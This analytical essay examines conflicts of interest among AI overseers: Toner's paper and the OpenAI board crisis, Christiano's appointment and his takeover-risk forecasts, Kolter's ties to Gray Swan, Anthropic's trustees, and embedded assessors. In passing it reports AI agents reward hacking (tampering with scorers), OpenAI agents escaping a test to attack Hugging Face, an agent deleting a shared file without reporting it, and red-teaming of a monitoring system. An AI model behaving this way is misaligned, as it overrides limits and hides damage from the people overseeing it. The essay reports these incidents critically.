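# Conflicts of interest when AI overseers also publish their own analysis

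## Helen Toner and Paul Christiano: OpenAI directors who published while in office

A nonprofit board controls OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Helen Toner and Paul Christiano both kept research careers elsewhere while serving on it, and both published on the risks it oversees. Toner was director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre, when she co-wrote a paper in October 2023 that compared OpenAI unfavourably with a rival. Within weeks Sam Altman, the chief executive, was trying to get her off the board. Christiano, who works on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), joined in September 2026. He wrote on the same day that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. OpenAI's nonprofit praised his independence when announcing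 his appointment.

### The paper and the reprimand

*Decoding Intentions*, which Toner wrote with Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels, is mostly about governments. The three asked how policymakers can tell whether a promise about AI is sincere. Their answer, drawn from the study of international relations, is to look for costly signals, meaning statements or actions that will leave the sender worse off if the sender backs down. CSET's executive summary lists four mechanisms. Tying hands means committing before an audience that will notice a retreat. Sunk costs are incurred at the start, as when a government builds a facility for testing AI models. Installment costs are incurred later, as with years of verification. Reducible costs are also incurred at the start, but the sender can earn them back over time, as with investment in models whose workings people can interpret. Toner and her co-authors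 applied this framework to military AI, to governments' talk of "democratic AI", and to companies that release large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

The trouble came from the paper's pages on chatbots. OpenAI had published a system card, a document on a model's risks, alongside GPT-4 in March 2023. Risk researchers received it well, but Toner and her two co-authors judged it a poor signal of OpenAI's commitment to safety because the launch of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it. They wrote that the launch had alarmed competitors into speeding up or bypassing their own safety and ethics reviews, and that Google had opened a fast track for new products. They also listed other people's complaints about OpenAI, which concerned copyright, the working conditions of the people who label its data, and how easily users could get past its models' safeguards. They viewed Anthropic,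 founded by former OpenAI staff, more favourably. It had held back its chatbot, Claude, until another company released something comparable. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* quoted a sentence in which they credited Anthropic with avoiding the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to have set off. The delay counted as an installment cost because Anthropic gave up future revenue.

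Toner and her co-authors wrote that OpenAI had meant ChatGPT as an inconspicuous "research preview", and that the race that followed was a side effect. This is milder than the passage's reputation, and nearer the reverse of the accusation The Decoder described, that OpenAI had deliberately fuelled the hype around AI. They even offered the company an excuse, writing that the model underneath ChatGPT was already in wide use and that this was "presumably" why OpenAI had not felt the need for detailed published safety testing. "Presumably" is an odd word for a sitting director of OpenAI to use. It suggests that Toner leaked nothing, since she was guessing at the company's reasons like any outsider. It also raises the question of why she did not ask, or what answer she got if she did.

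Altman objected to the paper in an email telling colleagues that he had reprimanded Toner, according to a New York Times report relayed in the Daily Beast's *Sam Altman Sought to Oust OpenAI Board Member Before Firing*. The Times reported that he called the paper dangerous to the company, particularly while the US Federal Trade Commission was investigating how OpenAI had used data. He added, "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight." Toner replied that it was an academic paper about how hard it is for the public to read the intentions of countries and companies. According to The New Yorker, she later apologised to the board, though only for failing to foresee how people might take the paper.

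Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and also a director, shared Altman's view. He testified in a 2025 deposition that publishing the paper was a strange thing for Toner to do and "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a board member. He had discussed with Altman whether she should leave. Sutskever voted to fire Altman a few weeks later, so loyalty to the chief executive is unlikely to explain his objection.

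### What the dispute had to do with the firing

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors (Toner, Sutskever, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo) removed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. After a staff revolt and pressure from Microsoft, Altman returned in under five days. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and Altman regained his own seat the following March (Fortune, 2024).

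The paper played a smaller part in this than much of the early coverage implied. After the reprimand, Altman approached directors one at a time about replacing Toner. When they discussed these conversations with each other, some concluded that he had misrepresented colleagues as supporting her removal. In 2023 the only source for this account was an unnamed person who spoke to The New Yorker. Toner gave the account herself on a podcast in May 2024, and McCauley supported it in May 2026 when she testified at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, McCauley testified that Altman had lied to another director about whether McCauley intended to remove Toner.

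Altman disputes the charge of deceit. The Decoder reports that he called his approach "ham-fisted" and the discussions a normal boardroom debate, and ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* quotes his trial testimony that he "was not trying to deceive the board". The trial did not settle the matter, because Musk's claims concerned OpenAI's turn towards profit and nobody asked the advisory jury to decide what Altman told Sutskever about McCauley. The judge adopted the jury's verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, as KTVU's *Live updates* reported.

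So the dispute damaged trust, but it arrived late. Toner said in 2024 that the press had "way overplayed" the paper, and that Altman's campaign against her began in late October 2023, when directors were already talking seriously about firing him. Fortune (2024) summarised the same interview by reporting that things came to a head after the paper, which gives it more importance than she did. The older grievances were substantial. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a digest of reporting by the journalist Keach Hagey, Altman told the board in the winter of 2022 that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three contentious enhancements to GPT-4; Toner later learned that it had approved one. Toner also testified, in a video deposition that the Daily Journal covered, that the directors found out about ChatGPT's launch from social media. (On that point her own paper helps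 the other side a little. If OpenAI saw ChatGPT as a minor preview, its managers had less reason to tell the board.)

By the spring of 2026, more had been published about distrust of Altman, but very little more about the paper. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) described memos in which Sutskever and Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic, each collected alleged deceptions. The one formal inquiry, which the law firm WilmerHale conducted for OpenAI in early 2024, is of little use here. In *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*, the reporter complained that the firm's findings were kept out of writing. OpenAI issued a press release of some 800 words that blamed a breakdown of trust.

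A more suspicious reading is that the paper was only a pretext. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, whom Willison (2023) quoted days after the firing, argued that expelling Toner over a page that no one had read would have given Altman a temporary majority, which he could use to choose every later director. The board had been fighting for over a year about who should fill its empty seats, according to the Times, which Willison cited. Altman and his ally Greg Brockman needed two more votes for a majority on a board of six but only one on a board of five, and Sutskever had already shown some sympathy for Altman's position on Toner. This does not prove what Altman intended, but it shows why a quarrel over an obscure paper could threaten control of the whole organisation, and why the other directors reacted as they did.

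### Loyalty to the company and duty to the mission

The case against Toner rests on the duty of loyalty, which under American law requires directors to put the corporation's interests ahead of their own and anyone else's, and to keep its confidences. Because directors hear things that outsiders do not, readers, including regulators, treat a director's criticism as informed even when it draws only on public facts. On this argument, Toner had a vote and direct access to the chief executive, so she could have raised her criticism inside OpenAI, where it might have changed something, but she published it instead, along with praise for a competitor.

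It matters that the competitor was Anthropic, because there was also a complaint about Toner's connections to the company. She had worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation with ties to Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's co-founder Daniela Amodei. Lawyers asked about these connections at length in Sutskever's deposition. Within days of the firing, OpenAI's directors were also talking to Anthropic about a merger, though the talks soon ended because of practical obstacles. A former employer's link by marriage is a weak reason to think that Toner slanted a paragraph in Anthropic's favour, and no evidence in the public accounts suggests that she did. But a conflict of interest exists when circumstances create a risk of bias, whether or not bias follows. The usual remedy is disclosure, which would have been easy here.

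Toner's defenders answered that OpenAI was not an ordinary corporation. Its nonprofit existed to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most valuable work, benefits all of humanity, and it had warned investors that they might never make money. According to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, the company's charter gave Toner the power to halt the effort to build such a system. Less than two months before the firing, Platformer's writer had asked her on stage whether she would ever use that power, and she demurred. On this view, a director's duty is to the mission, and saying that a product launch set off a careless race does not betray it. During the crisis, Toner reportedly said that even the company's collapse could be consistent with the mission. Sympathetic readers took her to mean that OpenAI under Altman's sole control might be worse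 than no OpenAI. Robison (2023), in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*, reported that she later complained of an "intimidation" tactic by a company lawyer.

I think the mission argument refutes the charge of disloyalty, at least for a paper that revealed no secrets and made fair points. It is a weaker justification for publishing the paper. Toner and her co-authors were writing for policymakers, and nothing in the paper looks like an attempt to change OpenAI's conduct. A director with a duty to the mission must press management hard and, if needed, dismiss it, but it doesn't follow that publishing this comparison under a director's name was necessary for the mission.

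A better argument for letting her publish came up in the online debate that week. If directors may write about their own organisation only when they approve of it, their approval is worthless to readers. A consistent rule would have to bar them from writing about it at all. Under that rule, Toner would have had to give up either her board seat or writing about a central case study in her field. OpenAI would have had to look for overseers among people who do not study AI companies for a living.

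Part of Altman's complaint still holds. A director who is about to publish a comparison between her organisation and its closest rival can tell her colleagues first, so that they can prepare for questions from a regulator, without giving them a veto. Toner seems to concede about this much in her apology.

### Christiano's two posts

Christiano's history with OpenAI is longer than Toner's. He led alignment research there from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit he still heads, and joined the US government's AI testing centre, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

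The OpenAI Foundation, as OpenAI's controlling nonprofit is now called, announced Paul Christiano's appointment on 9 September 2026. He joined the Foundation's board and became a full member of its Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which oversees safety across OpenAI and can halt a model release. He is a non-voting observer on the board of the operating company, OpenAI Group PBC. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* blurred this distinction by placing him on both boards of directors.

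The announcement also described Christiano, in the present tense, as a Senior Tech Advisor at CAISI. A footnote said that in that role he "will recuse himself from all OpenAI-related matters as well as all model evaluations". Someone who recuses himself from particular decisions keeps his post, so on the day of his appointment Christiano was to hold both jobs.

It is unclear whether Christiano still advises CAISI. Axios wrote that he "served" as an adviser, which may be a slip or may reflect a departure already under way. In November the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, introduced him as head of the Alignment Research Center and listed his government work under "previously". But Patel was referring to his earlier job as head of AI safety at CAISI's predecessor, and didn't mention the advisory post. The Foundation's statement is the most direct evidence, but it covers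 only September. Someone should clear this up, since a recusal matters only if he still holds the advisory post.

Christiano's recusal covers every model evaluation as well as OpenAI's business. Stepping back from OpenAI's business was the minimum, since federal conflict-of-interest law already restricts officials from working on matters that affect the finances of an organisation they direct. The broader recusal also prevents an OpenAI director from evaluating its competitors' models for the government, possibly before release. Christiano remains a government adviser, but CAISI loses much of the advice it wanted from him, because the Foundation said he had worked on evaluating frontier models there.

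The footnote doesn't cover Christiano's role at OpenAI, where most of the risk lies. If CAISI tests an OpenAI model and finds a problem, he may sit on the committee that decides what OpenAI does about it. If he took part in earlier government tests of OpenAI's models, he could now be reviewing his own work. Recusal stops an adviser from learning more about rivals' unreleased systems, but Christiano still knows whatever he learned before taking the new job. Neither the announcement nor his own statement discloses whether he receives a fee or still holds any stake from his years at the company.

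Christiano also has an older self-review problem, because OpenAI's training methods descend in part from his own. The published evidence suggests that this has not made him lenient toward them, since one of his main worries is that labs use reinforcement learning to make AI agents maximize their reward.

### What he published

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, dated 9 September, Christiano (2026) argued that AI systems may soon do all the work of AI research. Their improvements would then produce more and better automated researchers, and if that loop is strong enough to overcome diminishing returns and limits on computing power, six months of it could bring more algorithmic progress than the field has made in nearly a decade. He also argued that training for reward could push agents to seek power and hide what they do, and he thought recent public incidents had made this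 more than theoretical. If he is right about both and alignment does not improve, he expects people to lose control permanently, after which most of them could die.

In a footnote, Christiano put this risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He called these figures subjective beliefs and said he had no model precise enough to keep them stable. Together they imply a risk of roughly 6% in each of the second and third years, so he expected the danger to grow, though not steeply.

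He wrote that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's practices in particular, and he asked the world to judge all developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. He also wrote that the seriousness of his new colleagues encouraged him.

Christiano's one-year risk estimate rose from 4% in September to about 10% in November, in under ten weeks. The comparison is loose because the September figure was for catastrophic loss of control and the November one was for takeover. In early November he opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, where he called an AI takeover a high risk within three years, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). On 16 November, he said on Patel's podcast that the one-year risk was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He put the chance of superintelligence within a year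 at perhaps one in three if developers do not slow down, and the takeover risk at well over 10% if they race ahead without precautions. Constantin reports that he pointed to hundreds of new mathematical results from OpenAI and Anthropic systems in about a month.

He also went from forecasting to telling the labs what to do. As Constantin sets out his argument, if a lab reached a dangerous point and slowed down, a rival state could steal its models or methods and carry on, so a lab with weak security loses the option of stopping later. Improvements in training algorithms are especially easy to steal, and he said of work on them, "I think they should stop that right now." Fixing the security would take months at least, possibly six to twelve. He admitted that few people share this view.

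### Reactions, and what "private citizen" can mean

Christiano was received more warmly than Toner. Zvi Mowshowitz, a widely read AI commentator, told readers in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) that Christiano's words mattered more than his own commentary on them, and urged them to listen to the whole podcast. Sceptics criticised the appointment. Begeek's *Paul Christiano rejoint OpenAI en pleine crise sur la sécurité* (2026) called it a very political signal and not a reassuring one, since it came while OpenAI was facing fresh criticism over its safety procedures. Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026) was a fairly neutral report, but its headline used "doomer", a label that many safety researchers dislike. Begeek treated Christiano as cover for OpenAI, while "doomer" hints that he made up his mind long ago.

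On the podcast he said that he was speaking as a private citizen and was not reporting the board's views. This does some good because listeners know that the board has not adopted his position. It also committed him to keeping his colleagues' views private, and he did so. Discussing a pause, he said that one would be reasonably likely to happen if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to it, but he did not say where anyone stood. His colleagues can go on arguing with him in private without reading about it afterwards.

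Even so, Constantin's headline understandably called Christiano an "OpenAI board member". Many researchers have alarming forecasts, and his was news because of his position on the board. Altman had made the same point about Toner in 2023. She had also written in another capacity, as a CSET researcher, but that did not help her.

The label also doesn't show where a director's knowledge comes from. Christiano said on the podcast that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside both OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, with enough access to extract most of their algorithmic work. Patel mentioned outside researchers who had used Claude to reach OpenAI's internal code, so at least part of this was already public, but listeners could not tell whether the rest was. When a member of a lab's safety committee says the lab's security is bad, people wonder what he has seen, whereas they would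 judge an ordinary researcher's claim by the argument for it.

Christiano's published views could also complicate his vote on a release. Suppose OpenAI brings the SSC a model that it trained with new algorithms, under the security that Christiano has called inadequate. If he votes to release it, people will ask what changed since November. If he votes against it, supporters of the release will say that he decided before he saw the evidence. In the terms Toner and her co-authors used, he has tied his hands. What a person would lose by backing down makes their public commitment believable, but it also makes them slower to change their mind. That is a fair exchange for an advocate but a real loss for someone who has to judge each release on its own evidence. Calling oneself a private citizen does not reduce that loss, because the same reputation is at stake in both roles.

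I would not conclude that he should have kept quiet. He would have brought the same beliefs to the committee either way, and publishing them lets outsiders see what they are. It also gives the public a technically serious account of the risk from someone close to it. But outsiders can check his votes against his words only if they learn how he voted, and they won't if the SSC's deliberations stay closed. The timing of publication is easier to fix. Central banks impose quiet periods before their decisions, and the same rule would keep people from reading a member's general forecasts as comments on a model the committee is reviewing.

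### Why the outcomes differed

Toner and Christiano were directors of the same company under the same chief executive, and Christiano's message appears far harsher. Toner had written that a rival handled one product launch more responsibly. Christiano said that the whole industry was heading for an unacceptable chance of catastrophe and should stop part of its core research. Yet Toner faced a campaign to remove her, while Christiano was still on the board in mid-November, ten weeks in.

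OpenAI knew Christiano's views when it appointed him. Mowshowitz remarks that, apart from the timing, Christiano might have described much the same world ten years ago. The OpenAI Foundation said in its announcement that he took catastrophic risk seriously, called him "an independent voice" on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate, and welcomed people prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions, so it could hardly reprimand him for challenging them. Toner's paper, by contrast, surprised her colleagues. This difference seems quite important to me, and an appointing body can control it by agreeing in advance what a new director will go on publishing.

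Christiano's demands applied to Anthropic as well as OpenAI, and he deliberately avoided singling out his own company's practices. This makes the podcast hard to read as an advertisement for a competitor.

The mood had also changed since 2023, when Altman feared for OpenAI's standing with a regulator. By September 2026, calls for a slowdown were coming from inside the labs, as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported. Christiano's statement cites a post by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, on the dangers of rapid self-improvement. OpenAI was under scrutiny after a series of incidents in which its AI agents broke out of their restraints and got into outside computer systems, so a director known for worrying about such incidents was clearly useful to the company. Begeek's cynicism is partly justified, since a company may tolerate a critic because he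 makes it look careful. But Christiano's oversight still has some value, because he can vote, and his public resignation would embarrass OpenAI more than never having appointed him.

In 2023 a single seat could decide who controlled the board, and removing Toner would have brought Altman within one vote of control. Christiano joined a board with a different structure, which OpenAI had settled in its October 2025 recapitalisation after year-long reviews by the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Pushing out a safety director soon after such commitments would prompt questions from both attorneys general. If Gwern was even partly right about 2023, this difference between the boards matters more than anything either director wrote.

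With only two cases and this many differences between them, no one can say how much each difference contributed. The cases are also less comparable than they look, because Toner lost her seat after a vote, not over her paper. Altman tried to remove her over the paper and failed; she left the board in the settlement that followed her vote to fire him. Christiano has so far only given lectures and interviews, and ten weeks of those don't show whether OpenAI would tolerate him as readily if he voted to block a valuable model.

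## Zico Kolter and Anthropic's trustees: overseers who also lead research bodies

Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee that Christiano joined in September 2026, also heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University and co-founded Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for safety and security flaws. OpenAI uses Gray Swan's platform. In December 2026, Gray Swan published a ranking of how often AI agents cheat, and an OpenAI model came first. At Anthropic, outsiders elect directors through a trust. Two of the people who joined that trust in 2025 and 2026 run policy institutes that publish on AI.

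### The committee and its powers

When OpenAI (2024) announced Kolter's appointment to its board, the SSC's role was to make recommendations, and its members included Sam Altman, whose company it was reviewing. Altman left the committee later that year, and Kolter became its chair. In November 2025 the other members were Adam D'Angelo, who had voted to remove Altman in 2023, Paul Nakasone, a retired general who once led US Cyber Command, and the lawyer Nicole Seligman. With Christiano, the committee has five members, if nobody has left since.

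The committee's authority now rests partly on the agreements with the two attorneys general that accompanied OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring. Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who had campaigned against OpenAI's original plan, explained on a podcast, 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, that the committee can demand safety measures up to and including "halting the release of models or AI systems", even where OpenAI's other rules would allow the release. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that if the committee also decides what counts as safety and security, it can impose almost any condition.

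Kolter was more modest when he told the Associated Press that the committee could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met" (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*). He declined to say whether it had ever halted a release or demanded changes to one, because its proceedings are confidential. If it never has, outsiders can't tell whether it saw no need to or didn't dare.

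The agreements deal with independence mainly by separating boards. Kolter sits on the Foundation's board but not the operating company's. He may still attend all of the company's board meetings as an observer and see what the board learns about safety decisions. The Foundation also had to find another director from outside the company's board, and Christiano fits that description. The company's certificate of incorporation puts the mission ahead of profit on safety and security. The attorneys general meet the Foundation's board twice a year and senior staff four times a year, and they can sue if OpenAI breaks its commitments.

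All this protects the committee from the company's commercial interests, but it does much less about a member who has his own business in the same industry. Whitmer had a more practical worry. In November 2025 the SSC consisted of four part-time volunteers without permanent staff, and he wanted it to hire some. A committee without its own technical staff has to rely on evidence from the company it oversees or from outside testers, and Gray Swan is one of the best-known of these testers.

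### Kolter's company and its customers

Kolter's website lists his Carnegie Mellon job, his OpenAI directorship and SSC chair, his role as Chief Expert at the engineering firm Bosch, and his positions as co-founder and Chief Technical Advisor of Gray Swan. The advisor title, which OpenAI also used in 2024, is out of date. Gray Swan's company page, *Research-First AI Security*, lists him as Chief Scientist, one of four people on its leadership team. The change matters because people expect a chief scientist to answer for the company's science, while an advisor can plausibly know little about a particular project.

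Gray Swan works for OpenAI and its rivals. Link (2026) announced a $40 million investment round for the company in May 2026, naming Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as users of its platform and claiming more than 20 customers in all (*Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab*). None of the investors Link named is a frontier lab. Eleven recent system cards cited Gray Swan's work. According to the company's *Latest News*, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have also sponsored one of its competitions, in which members of the public try to make AI agents misbehave.

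In *Fireside Chat with Zico Kolter*, a public conversation with the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, Kolter said that the labs "are the market for our assessment tools" but not for Gray Swan's defensive products, which it sells to other companies.

This creates a conflict of interest inside the SSC, regardless of what Gray Swan publishes. If OpenAI brings the committee a model and part of the evidence that it is safe comes from Gray Swan, Kolter would be judging his own company's work for a customer on whose parent board he sits. Gray Swan would benefit if he found the evidence strong and be embarrassed if he found it weak. He may be scrupulous in either case, and no public evidence suggests otherwise.

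*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), a critique of AI evaluators' conflict policies, describes how the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology handle a similar conflict among experts who write treatment guidelines. An expert with a relevant tie to a company, including one that makes a competing product, may join the discussion but may not vote on the recommendations affected by that tie. On the SSC, Kolter could likewise explain what Gray Swan's tests do and don't measure, then leave the vote on that evidence to others.

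Such a recusal rule would have had a serious drawback in 2025, because Kolter was the only machine learning researcher on the committee. Without him, an executive, a general and a lawyer would have had to decide whether a technical test was adequate. Christiano's arrival greatly reduces that problem, because he can assess the evidence and did not sell it.

Dan Hendrycks, a Gray Swan founder who directs the Center for AI Safety, has already removed a conflict more drastically, by giving up his stake in the company and staying on as an unpaid adviser. In 2024 he had faced complaints that he might profit from SB 1047, a California bill, co-sponsored by his centre's advocacy arm, that would have required safety measures of the largest AI developers. Kolter's title at Gray Swan has instead changed from adviser to executive, while OpenAI's committee has gained power.

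He has also published opinions on the risks he oversees, though they are less dramatic than Christiano's. In the conversation with Shlegeris, he described three stages of danger, in which outsiders manipulate AI systems, people use capable systems to do harm, and finally people lose control of the AI itself. He works mostly on the first two and admitted that the third had long seemed hypothetical to him. He expected that, in the near future, widely available systems would worry society more than systems that labs keep to themselves. This view of where an overseer should look is relevant to his committee, whose most explicit power concerns releases. No release was involved when OpenAI agents broke out of a cybersecurity test in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

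The conversation also shows how hard it is to keep the roles apart. Shlegeris asked how likely it was that OpenAI was running an AI agent on a system with access to its own weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Kolter began to decline, then said that this was not happening as far as he was aware. Although he had come to give his personal views, the question was about something he might know through his role at OpenAI.

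### The ranking of cheating agents

Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers 17 benchmarks, on 1 December 2026. The benchmark that drew the most attention measures reward hacking, where an agent finds a shortcut to a good score instead of doing the job. Gray Swan tested 20 models on 25 scenarios. According to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026), the scenarios span 11 environments and Gray Swan ran each variant five times. A run counts as cheating if the agent tampers with the scorer, reaches the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should have respected.

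| Models | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Google's Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| xAI's Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places. The gap between the top and the bottom is too large for a few odd scenarios to explain. Each score averages the 25 scenarios, so a single scenario can move it by at most four percentage points. Gemini 3.8 Flash must have cheated in at least 16 scenarios to reach 62.8%.

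The order near the top is much less secure. Astra leads the best Anthropic models by 3.3 points, which is less than one scenario can be worth. Astra would score 0.8% if it cheated one time in five in a single scenario and never in the other 24. Faisal reports a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which covers almost the whole gap between Astra's score and that of the best Gemini model. If a tester's preferences affected such a table, even unconsciously, it would most likely be through the choice of scenarios, which could change the top of the ranking without changing the bottom.

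Nothing in the published results suggests that this happened. Google's newest models did best on indirect prompt injection, where attackers hide instructions in material that an agent reads. Although Nvidia worked with Gray Swan on 12 new benchmarks, its Nemotron 3.5 Super VL came last on the injection test, succumbing 94.3% of the time within 15 attacks. A company that sells to competing labs also has a strong commercial reason not to be caught favouring one of them.

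Gray Swan's public test results are more likely to be distorted by its private testing business than by bias. OpenAI and Anthropic both use its platform. A lab that pays for private tests can fix the weaknesses found, and its next model may then do well on public tests in the same style. Part of that would be real improvement, and part might be familiarity with how Gray Swan writes its scenarios. Gray Swan sensibly keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, but readers also need to know how closely the private evaluations it sells resemble the public ones.

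Gray Swan says that it pays for the public tests itself, under a written conflict-of-interest policy, and keeps editorial control of the results. It is also public knowledge that Gray Swan sells private evaluations to developers. Faisal quotes Kolter as Gray Swan's co-founder, and InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of TechCrunch's report, adds that he is its chief scientist. Neither article mentions that he is a director of the nonprofit that controls the company ranked first. Link's announcement in May also quoted him and named OpenAI as a user without mentioning the directorship.

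The connection is public. OpenAI disclosed the Gray Swan role when it appointed Kolter, his website lists both posts, and Latent Space's *Red-Teaming after Mythos* introduced him as an OpenAI board member when he appeared with Gray Swan's chief executive. But most people will see the ranking in a news story or a chart, and Gray Swan could easily disclose the connection in a sentence next to the chart.

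Disclosure alone doesn't show whether the ranking is right. Gray Swan publishes its data free, broken down by model and environment, so anyone can redo the averages, but they can't judge whether the scenarios were fair or whether a given run deserved the label. In one run Faisal describes, an agent asked to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. Some readers would call that cheating and others carelessness. Gray Swan could let readers decide by retiring a few scenarios each year and publishing them with full records of what the agents did.

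An outside body could also rerun the private scenarios under a confidentiality agreement. Gray Swan has suitable partners, since it ran a competition with Britain's AI Security Institute in 2025 and the American institute helped judge it. Rerunning the same scenarios would catch scoring mistakes but not a skewed selection of scenarios, so the outsiders would also have to write some of their own and check whether the ranking stayed the same.

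Kolter's recusal would have to cover every model in the ranking, not only OpenAI's, because any decision about a rival's score also affects OpenAI's place. He would need to stay out of choosing the scenarios, defining what counts as cheating and deciding when to publish. That is a serious restriction for a chief scientist, and Gray Swan would lose some of his expertise on its most visible project. He could still work on the benchmark's general design before anyone has seen a score.

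A weaker rule could miss him. Bak-Coleman criticises AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, for covering only whether staff working on an evaluation also work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time. An executive who supervises those staff but does not run the tests might not count. The Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) is stricter about organisations, and says evaluators inside labs should have no other significant commercial business with them. This condition doesn't apply to the tracker, which is not an embedded evaluation, but a firm that earns much of its income from the labs it ranks would struggle to meet it.

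### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's outside overseers, the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, are further from individual decisions. They choose some of the directors who supervise the people deciding whether to release a model, but don't vote on releases themselves. The Trust, which the company described publicly in September 2023, holds a special class of shares that lets it elect and remove directors. The number of directors it could elect was to grow in stages, reaching a majority of the board within four years. It chose Jay Kreps, chief executive of the software company Confluent, in 2024 and Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. The 2023 arrangement also entitles the trustees to advance notice of certain major corporate actions.

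Anthropic's safeguards in 2023 mostly concerned money. Trustees were to have no financial interest in the company. After the first group, trustees were to elect their successors to one-year terms. A large enough supermajority of shareholders could still change the Trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic's description of the Trust contained no rule on what trustees, or institutions they run, may publish about AI.

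Anthropic's first trustees included Jason Matheny, who led the RAND Corporation, a large American research institute, and Christiano, who helped oversee Anthropic before he oversaw OpenAI. Anthropic said Matheny left in December 2023 to avoid possible conflicts with RAND's policy work. Christiano left the following April for his government job. Both treated the overlap between their roles as a reason to leave, and there was no suggestion that either had done anything wrong.

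The Trust then appointed people in much the same position as Matheny. Richard Fontaine, who joined in June 2025, was chief executive of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who joined in January 2026, was president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Both institutes publish on AI policy. One possible reason for the different treatment is that RAND does much of its research under government contract, so its advice can become policy more directly. If so, that would make a useful rule, and Anthropic should write it down.

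Export controls are an example of this overlap. Anthropic has lobbied for tight limits on selling advanced AI chips to China, and CNAS researchers have written in favour of stronger enforcement. CNAS was publishing proposals for controlling AI chips by January 2024, well over a year before its chief executive, Fontaine, became an Anthropic trustee, which suggests that it did not take this position to help the company. A new CNAS paper would be harder to judge, because the earlier record can't show what the institute would have written if Fontaine were not a trustee.

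In 2025, before the Trust chose him, Cuéllar co-led a report for California's governor on regulating the most advanced AI models. It favoured more transparency from developers and more assessment by outsiders, and that autumn the state passed a transparency law with Anthropic's support. Those views may help to explain his appointment, but they can't be a result of it. Choosing him for them would hardly be improper, since a trust meant to keep a company to a public mission should want people with considered views about the public interest. Trustees also never vote on releases, so they have less opportunity to prejudge one.

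Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 makes the overlap more delicate, because trustees who receive advance notice of major corporate actions may now hold information that could move the share price. Securities law forbids them to trade on it or tip off others, but their institutes remain free to publish on chip exports, new regulation or Anthropic's competitors, which also matter to investors. Such an institute could disclose the trusteeship in every paper on AI and have someone other than the trustee approve the text. Its researchers would remain free to write what they think, and the trustee would give up only some control over one part of the institute's work.

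## Outside assessors working inside AI labs

An embedded assessor works inside a lab but is paid by another organisation. Unlike directors and trustees, most embedded assessors publish as part of their job, and the lab they write about can ask them to remove material. In October 2026 Anthropic let in a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models. The next month OpenAI announced agreements to embed assessors from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

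### From pledge to pilot

Both labs had tried the idea on a small scale before they promised anything. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the two trials. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The assessors could not query the model involved or access the infrastructure data directly. There was also so much material that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

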